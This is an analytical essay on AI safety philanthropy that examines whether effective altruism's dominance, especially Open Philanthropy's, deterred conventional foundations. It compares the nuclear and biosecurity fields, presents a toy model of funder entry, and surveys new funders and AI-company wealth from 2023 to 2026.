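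People had also moved between conventional funders and those linked to effective altruism. Carl Robichaud, who directs Longview's nuclear programme, led Carnegie's nuclear grantmaking for more than a decade, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Toma, writing five months before FTX collapsed, said that established nuclear funders had welcomed Longview. A Founders Pledge fund partly paid for her report, so she had some reason to be polite. But Carnegie's decision to work with both groups more than two years after the collapse supports her account.

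This is fairly good evidence that a large conventional foundation did not mind being associated with effective altruists, but weaker evidence about foundations that have no programme in the field yet. Carnegie already worked on nuclear risk and needed partners after others had left, whereas a foundation with no stake in AI safety can avoid an awkward partner by staying out. Carnegie's appeal to other foundations had also brought in few. The only new member announced by January 2026 was Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation, which was already devoted to catastrophic risks.

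Carnegie also paid for some research on AI. In 2022 Toma named it alongside Open Philanthropy as a main source of money for work on emerging technologies and nuclear weapons. A later round of 20 grants from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, eight of them made through the consortium, included research on how AI is changing nuclear risks. If an AI system misread a radar signal and helped to start a nuclear war, that would be an AI catastrophe. Carnegie could fund research on that danger within a programme it had run since 1983, as we would expect if poor fit was the main reason foundations stayed out of the rest of the field.

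### Biosecurity after Sloan

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which mainly supports science, began a biosecurity programme in 2000, the year before anthrax sent through the post killed five Americans. It reports spending $44.1 million on the programme by 2010. The money helped Interpol train police forces to prevent bioterrorism. It also supported an influential report on biological research that terrorists could misuse, and what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

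Sloan, a conventional funder, spent a decade on bioterrorism without knowing how likely an attack was, and it started before the attacks that made the danger well known. GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013) records that Sloan's programme director was not aware of any estimate of the probability of bioterrorism or the size of the risk. But Sloan had more evidence of danger than an AI funder did. The Soviet Union had employed about 20,000 people in a secret biological weapons programme, and natural epidemics had killed millions.

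Sloan typically works on a subject for about ten years, so its departure from biosecurity in 2010 needs no special explanation. American government funding for biodefence had grown more than twentyfold since 2000, which may also have crowded Sloan out. By July 2013 Carnegie and MacArthur had stopped funding biosecurity too. Olsiewski did not give their reasons, but she thought the field was short of money because people lose interest when several years pass without an attack.

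GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy later emerged, spoke to Olsiewski because it was considering whether biosecurity needed new donors. One of its two researchers on the call was Alexander Berger, who later ran Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme began about two years after the call. According to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, the programme has since made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, about six times what Sloan spent.

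Sloan, Carnegie and MacArthur had all left the field before Open Philanthropy arrived, so it cannot have driven them out. Effective altruists had found a neglected problem that conventional foundations had recently abandoned. Someone who looked at the field in 2020 without knowing its history might have concluded that effective altruism had driven the others away.

How dominant Open Philanthropy became depends on what counts as biosecurity. Health funders such as Wellcome and the Gates Foundation spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on infectious diseases, including vaccines and outbreak tracking, and Open Philanthropy spends far less. Far fewer other funders support preparation for the worst cases, such as an engineered virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people. There seems to be no reliable figure for Open Philanthropy's share of that work.

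COVID-19 should have been a strong test of whether better evidence of a risk attracts funders. It caused tens of millions of deaths, far more than any AI incident, yet Founders Pledge found in 2023 that many traditional philanthropists had the same "pandemic fatigue" as politicians. Founders Pledge was appealing for donations in that report, so it had reason to stress neglect. Still, if the pandemic did not draw many conventional funders to catastrophic biosecurity, it is unsurprising that laboratory experiments on chatbots have not drawn them to AI safety.

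### How far the comparison goes

The table sets out the main differences between the three fields.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biosecurity | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conventional funders | Carnegie, MacArthur | Sloan, Carnegie, MacArthur | A few, such as Leverhulme |
| What happened to them | MacArthur decided to leave in 2020; Carnegie stayed | All three had left by 2013 | Most never entered |
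| Large grants from effective altruist funders | From about 2022 | From about 2015 | From about 2016 |
| Evidence of the danger | Two destroyed cities and thousands of warheads | Epidemics, state weapons programmes and the anthrax letters | Mostly arguments and forecasts before 2023 |
| Government involvement | Very large since the 1940s | Large after 2001 | Small before 2023 |

Conventional foundations gave far more to nuclear risk than to AI risk. The deterrence claim predicts this, but so do several rival explanations. Nuclear weapons are older and their effects are much better documented, and foundations had built up nuclear programmes, staff and university partners long before effective altruism existed.

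AI safety had no long-standing funders to retain, so it is fairer to compare how well each field attracted new ones. From 2015 to 2023, most of the important new donors in nuclear and catastrophic biological risk seem to have been effective altruists. However, Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the Peace and Security Funders Group had tripled since its founding, to more than 50 members. But most of the work these funders support is not about nuclear weapons, and MacArthur's Valerie Chang told the magazine that the nuclear field had "not attracted the attention it deserves" from other major funders.

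The other fields also indicate roughly how much money AI safety might have received if nobody had associated it with effective altruism. The figures below, which ignore inflation, add conventional money at various rates to the $431 million that the four main AI safety funds gave from 2017 to 2023.

| Added conventional money | Amount per year | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 78% |
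| As much as Sloan gave to biosecurity | $4.4M | 73% |
| As much as MacArthur gave to nuclear issues | $15M | 63% |
| As much as all philanthropists gave to nuclear issues | $47M | 44% |

If a funder as generous as MacArthur had given every year for seven years, Open Philanthropy would still have provided well over half of the total. Bringing its share down to half would have taken $34 million a year, nearly three-quarters of what all philanthropists were giving to nuclear issues. It is hard to believe that conventional funders would have given that much to a new and much more speculative danger.

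However, nuclear giving may be too low a benchmark, because AI was fashionable by the end of this period, as the ten-foundation pledge of 2023 shows. Open Philanthropy might also have given less to AI safety if others had given more, in which case its share would have fallen further than the table suggests.

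## Did concentrated funding reproduce itself?

Concentrated funding helped keep itself concentrated, but outsiders' fear of the effective altruist label was probably one of the weaker reasons. Open Philanthropy's giving kept growing, most of the field's grantmakers came from a small circle, and many recipients hardly looked for money outside it. After 2023, other funders arrived or grew while effective altruism's reputation got worse. Most of these funders already belonged to the field or had made their money in technology, so they are poor evidence of how foundations like Ford and MacArthur saw the movement.

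### How the loop is supposed to work

The last link in the deterrence claim is a loop:

1. Open Philanthropy makes a grant, and people who follow the field take it as a sign that the recipient belongs to effective altruism.
2. Outside donors who dislike the association give their money elsewhere.
3. The recipient goes back to Open Philanthropy for what it still needs, and comes to depend on it more.
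4. The next outside donor to look at the recipient sees an even closer connection.

Nobody seems to have documented a case of all four steps. The closest description is a comment on the effective altruism movement's forum, under a post that estimated that Open Philanthropy provided 89 percent of effective altruist funding for all causes in 2023. The commenter argued that a grant from Open Philanthropy had come to mark its recipient as an effective altruist organisation. In the commenter's view, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna lost little by supporting such groups because people already connected them with the movement, but other rich donors risked their reputations and got less credit for their generosity. The commenter's example was Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt's family, which did similar work but avoided any formal connection with the movement.

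The commenter's own employer fits the loop less well. Almost all its staff were effective altruists, yet most of its money came from a donor whom few people would call one. The link had not deterred that donor, who was nonetheless unlikely to appear on any list of the movement's funders. If other donors behave the same way, the label causes some funding to go uncounted without driving it out of the field, and the usual counts overstate Open Philanthropy's share. The post's writer replied that one more donor of this kind might lower the 89 percent to 85.

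Some large donors also did not hold back. In 2024 Open Philanthropy set up and managed a fund to fight lead poisoning in poorer countries, and raised $104 million for it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the contributors included the Gates Foundation and the ELMA Foundation. This shows that about two years after FTX collapsed, a very large conventional foundation could tolerate the association when it liked the cause. But lead poisoning is a measurable harm and fits Gates's mission, so we can't tell from this what Gates would have done about AI.

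### A toy model

A toy model, invented here as an illustration and not fitted to any data, gives a sense of how much the loop could matter. Suppose 20 outside funders might enter the field, and each one enters in a given year with probability

p = 0.1(1 − 0.8s)

where s is the dominant funder's share of the field's money. If no funder dominates and s is close to 0, each outsider has a 10 percent chance of entering. If one funder supplies everything, the chance falls to 2 percent.

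At s = 0.7, p is 0.044, so we should expect 20 × 0.044 = 0.88 new funders a year. At s = 0.3, p is 0.076, so we should expect 1.52. The more concentrated field therefore attracts 42 percent fewer new funders.

Even an effect this large would be hard to notice. The chance of a year with no new funders is 41 percent at the higher share and 21 percent at the lower one, so a few such years would be weak evidence of an effect.

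The loop in this model also can't raise the dominant funder's share, only slow its fall. Suppose the dominant funder gives $70 million a year and everyone else gives $30 million, each newcomer adds $5 million a year, and nobody already in the field changes what they give. After five years, the dominant funder's share falls from 70 percent to about 57 percent. If outsiders ignore the share and always enter with probability 0.1, it falls to about 50 percent. So five years of fairly strong deterrence would account for about seven percentage points of the dominant funder's share.

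The dominant funder would have to give about $10 million more in the first year alone to stay at 70 percent. Open Philanthropy's giving to AI safety grew much faster than that, roughly doubling in 2025. A donor whose fortune and sense of urgency are both growing can keep a high share this way, whatever outsiders think of it.

### Crowding out gives the same equation

The equation would be the same if the 20 funders had no opinion of effective altruism and lost interest because the dominant funder's share convinced them that somebody else had the problem covered. So we could not tell from even an accurate history of funding shares whether outsiders feared the effective altruism label or thought their money wasn't needed.

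Other observations could separate the two.

| What happens | If the label deters funders | If funders think the need is met |
|---|---|---|
| Every existing donor halves its giving, so the shares stay the same | No change | More funders enter |
| A donor of equal size with no ties to the movement replaces the dominant one | More funders enter | No change |
| Funders get a reliable way to give anonymously | More funders enter, if they fear scandal | No change |
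| The dominant funder leaves one subject | Outsiders enter only if the subject also loses the label | Outsiders enter |

There is a little evidence on anonymous giving. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that two anonymous donors were among the tentative first backers of Lightcone Commons, a fund launched in July 2026, with at least $3 million and $2 million. They may have wanted to avoid association with effective altruism, but they may equally have wanted to avoid a flood of requests for money, a common reason for rich people to give anonymously.

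The last row of the table is more useful, because Good Ventures did leave several subjects in 2024.

### What happened when Good Ventures withdrew

In 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, announced that it would stop funding a handful of subjects that together made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants. It said it lacked time, because it had expanded quickly and each new subject took up its leaders' attention, and that it wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. It also said that the decision came from Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

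The statement did not list the subjects, but people in the movement said they included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, the possible moral status of digital minds, and much of the rationalist community, including LessWrong. Good Ventures also became reluctant to support some right-of-centre groups working on AI policy.

The statement does not mention reputation, but Moskovitz discussed it at length on the movement's forum. He worried that work on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios", in which machines become conscious and turn on us. He said the cuts fell on areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". When readers concluded he was mainly protecting his public image, he objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a description. He was also considering stress, attention and political influence, all of which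 limited him more than money did.

We should take that objection seriously, since Moskovitz had little to gain by admitting to some of these motives and denying others. Still, several of the problems he described come from being held responsible for what other people do with a grant. In his example, Good Ventures had supported a group in 2019 that later backed a controversial San Francisco district attorney. Many people in the city still blamed him and Tuna for the district attorney, although the grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for the man. He had once considered endowing an independent grantmaker so that he could honestly say its choices were not his, but his staff told him that critics would hold him responsible anyway.

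Concern about reputation influenced Moskovitz, effective altruism's most generous donor, so it could easily have influenced a foundation president with no affection for the movement. This makes the deterrence claim more believable. But Moskovitz dropped the subjects he found hardest to defend and put more money into AI safety, so his case is better evidence that reputation affects which parts of a field a donor supports than that it keeps donors away from the field. One forum user also pointed out that most of the bad press had been about work that Good Ventures kept funding.

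Other donors partly filled the gaps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which then distributed Jaan Tallinn's money, had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in one round and gave more than $19 million. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, raised more than $1.1 million in a month. But one of the fund's advisers estimated that groups in the abandoned areas still had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as before. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, said that other donors had money ready for conservative policy groups and that promising groups were harder to find.

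The dominant funder's departure did bring in other money, as crowding out predicts, but apparently from people who already knew the grantees. No large conventional foundation seems to have stepped in. The label may have deterred them, since LessWrong was just as rationalist without Good Ventures' money. They may also have had no programme for the rights of digital minds, as most foundations surely don't.

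By October 2025 Good Ventures had partly reversed its decision. It was again willing to consider research on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. But caution about reputation persists among the field's own donors. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it found some of the recipient's public statements objectionable.

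### Who chooses the grants

Julian Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving for Astralis, a newer funder, expected this group to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, an average of at least $17 million to $33 million each.

Most of these people learned the job inside the movement. Relying on LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, the former head of an AI policy group looked up the staff of five leading funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview, and found nobody who had chosen grants at a traditional foundation. The former head was frustrated with how these funders had treated the policy group, but sent them a draft to correct. The main argument was that the funders judged most governance proposals informally, and the former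 head says none of their corrections changed it. In an earlier job, the former head had run competitions for homelessness grants in which applicants could read the scoring rules in advance and see everyone's scores afterwards.

An outside foundation would have struggled to follow the lead of funders who worked like this. It could see that Open Philanthropy had backed one group and rejected another, but often not why. And grantmakers who had never worked at a foundation like Ford or Hewlett probably had few friends there to tell about a promising grantee.

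Recruitment does not seem to have changed this much. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (posting on the forum as lukeprog, 2026) wrote that Coefficient regularly hired fewer grantmakers than it planned to, and had extended a deadline because too few people applied. One sceptical reader complained that organisations in the field begged for applicants and then turned nearly all of them away. Another noted that the four people Muehlhauser named as successful hires straight from university had all been to Harvard or Oxford. Hazell, who had helped with hiring, wanted more applications from "high-context" people, who already know the field well. That preference is sensible for a job that involves judging alignment research, but it tends to exclude experienced programme officers from other fields.

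Funders also find grantees largely through networks. Manifund lists 13 funders, which together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Only six accept general applications at any time, and they account for about $142 million, or 8 percent, of that total. Coefficient also invites proposals on particular subjects, so the 8 percent understates how open the field is. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, can be reached by email but does not answer most proposals, and Astralis takes no unsolicited requests.

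According to lukeprog, much of Coefficient's recent success in starting new organisations has come from finding founders outside its immediate networks. This should make the field less insular, but it does not diversify the field's sources of funding, because those founders start with Coefficient as their main donor.

### Why recipients seldom looked elsewhere

Many recipients made little effort to find outside money. One forum user's impression was that a great many effective altruist organisations did not try to get money from conventional funders. That would be rational for a small group, since building a relationship with a foundation can take years, while a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy already understood the work. Another user pointed out that grants usually covered only a project's costs. A business might spend a fifth or more of its budget on sales, but a research group with a $200,000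 grant for $200,000 of research had nothing left to pay a fundraiser.

Some people in the movement also blame Open Philanthropy. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, says Open Philanthropy declined to pay for his work on grant programmes meant to attract new donors, and discouraged him from doing that work. Moskovitz replied that he regretted it if this had happened. Another forum user thought Open Philanthropy had acted reasonably, because Tallinn was already willing to pay for the programmes.

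FTX made concentrated funding seem a less urgent problem. Moskovitz said that when Sam Bankman-Fried's money appeared, the field seemed to be getting a variety of donors at last, and that he became fixated on the lack of variety once the money was gone. He added that having a second donor had not protected his reputation either, because outsiders now saw him as a follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. Two donors linked to the same movement may spread the financial risk, but a scandal involving one will hurt both.

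All of this would have kept funding concentrated even if mainstream foundations had admired effective altruism. It could also have strengthened the field's association with effective altruism, since a field looks like one movement's project when insiders choose the grantees and the grantees seldom ask anyone else for money.

### Open Philanthropy's search for other donors

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk" in 2024. The organization published its appeal for more funders in October 2025, a month before it changed its name. By then it was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and it offered to draw up a list of grants for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year.

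Coefficient Giving said that when outside donors asked for advice, it could typically recommend grants that it thought were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This was partly because policy groups need donors who suit their politics and location, and Good Ventures can be only one kind of donor. Coefficient also admitted that it had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, a mistake that a second funder could have corrected. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some of that work.

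The estimate of two to five times comes from an organisation trying to attract donors, and nobody can check it. But it directly contradicts the belief that Open Philanthropy had the field covered. If crowding out had been the main obstacle for funders, the appeal should have brought in some conventional foundations. None seems to have announced that it was joining in response, though a year is a short time for a foundation to start a new programme.

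Open Philanthropy had more success with outside donors in other fields. About 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024, across all causes, came from funders other than Good Ventures. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger 2026) reports that this outside money more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million out of more than $1 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors gave over $300 million on Open Philanthropy's advice in about two years, mostly for global health. These donors were evidently comfortable taking advice from an organisation with deep roots in effective altruism, but most of them preferred causes with better evidence behind them.

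Tuna says the intention was always to share the research. In an account published by Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, she describes it as meant for "any donors operating from similar principles". This offer appeals most to people who already think much as she does.

Outside donors who follow Coefficient's advice will also diversify the sources of money more than the judgement about where it goes. If 20 donors each ask the same few grantmakers what to support, a research group those grantmakers dislike is not much better off. Coefficient seems aware of this. In AI safety it usually advises donors on their independent giving instead of pooling their money, and it has welcomed Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund as separate sources of advice.

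Some grantees limit the share of their budget they take from Coefficient. This protects their independence but can leave them short of money. A group that wants no more than half its funding from Coefficient, and raises $2 million elsewhere, can accept only $2 million from Coefficient. When asked why several well-regarded groups still needed funds in May 2026, lukeprog said that some of them were trying to diversify and that money from other sources was scarcer than Coefficient's.

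### Who arrived between 2023 and 2026?

If concentration and the label together kept funders out, recruiting them should have been hard in these years. Open Philanthropy still supplied most of the money, FTX had just disgraced the effective altruism movement, and by 2025 American officials were attacking the movement. Berger himself told Smith in 2026 that the effective altruist label had "a lot of baggage".

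Yet Manifund estimates that funders other than Coefficient gave about $157 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $852 million in 2026. This overstates the increase, because Manifund has no 2025 figures for two of the newer funders. About $34 million of the 2026 money is also Moskovitz's own, given through other funds. He provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Even with generous allowances for both, outside giving would grow several times over.

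The table shows where the money of the main new or growing funders comes from.

| Funder | Source of its money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Astralis Foundation | Over a dozen donors in several countries | No figure | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15M | $40M |
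| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | No figure | $10M |

The figure for Longview is much lower than the $350 million in the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is still uncertain. By November the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants, and that programme covers the effects of AI on young people as well as catastrophic risks.

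Few of these funders are conventional. Schmidt Sciences is the clearest case because it mainly supports academic science and has no roots in effective altruism. Beckers's fund may be another. Together they expect to give about $30 million in 2026, under 2 percent of the total. The OpenAI Foundation might also count on a literal reading, because it did not grow out of effective altruism, and including it would raise the share to 15 percent. But one of OpenAI's founders runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, and its wealth depends on the company whose products the research is meant to make safe. Its decision to fund this research is therefore no evidence of whether Ford or MacArthur disliked the effective altruism label.

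Schmidt Sciences is a more informative case. The people already in the field did not deter it. Advisers to its AI safety programme include Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and JueYan Zhang, founder of the Tactical Opportunities Fund. But it remains a small donor to AI safety and also funds work that speeds up AI progress. The official who had led the safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

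The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems not to have materialised and the fund has removed the figure from its website. The AI companies' AI Safety Fund, to which the Packard and McGovern foundations had contributed, made no grants in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be closing.

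According to the July bulletin, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new converts. The bulletin omitted Astralis, which was already making grants, and predated the GTR AI Safety Fund, which launched in September, but these two funders weaken the point only a little. Because some new funders did arrive, the strong form of the loop, in which a tainted and concentrated field attracts nobody, is wrong. A narrower form, in which only conventional foundations stay away, is still possible. Those foundations spent their AI money, including Humanity AI's, on other subjects, but poor fit explains that at least as well as the effective altruism label does.

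### Money from the AI companies

The next large source of money will probably be people who own shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Anthropic has since gone public. Smith reports that spending a tenth of the $370 billion each year would add roughly $40 billion to annual American giving. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than all 13 funders on Manifund's list combined expect to give in 2026. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much of the money would come to Coefficient, because the donors are individuals who will make their own decisions.

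Many of Anthropic's early staff came from effective altruism or sympathise with it, so the label is unlikely to deter them. According to one writer on the movement's forum, effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top cause, and some took jobs at AI companies. Those employees became rich from their shares and are now giving money to organisations run by other effective altruists. This loop could keep the funding in one community even if no conventional foundation were put off by the label.

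Jacobin makes a harsher version of the argument, claiming that AI safety grants mostly spread money around a self-selecting group of researchers and activists. It adds that AI safety can hardly be neglected when investors value Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. The first claim has some force, given how the field chooses its grantmakers. The second is much weaker, because investors are paying for a share of Anthropic's future profits, not for independent research on whether its models are dangerous.

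The new money may also make the field dependent on one industry instead of one donor. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. A fall in AI share prices could cut researchers' budgets, and the donors' wealth would rise with the value of the companies under study. Foundations that already distrust the field's ties to industry would have a new reason not to fund it.

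Some funders have tried to limit the problem. Astralis accepts no money from the major AI companies or their employees. In October 2026, Coefficient and Good Ventures said that when they invest in AI or biosecurity start-ups, they will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies their policy grants might affect.
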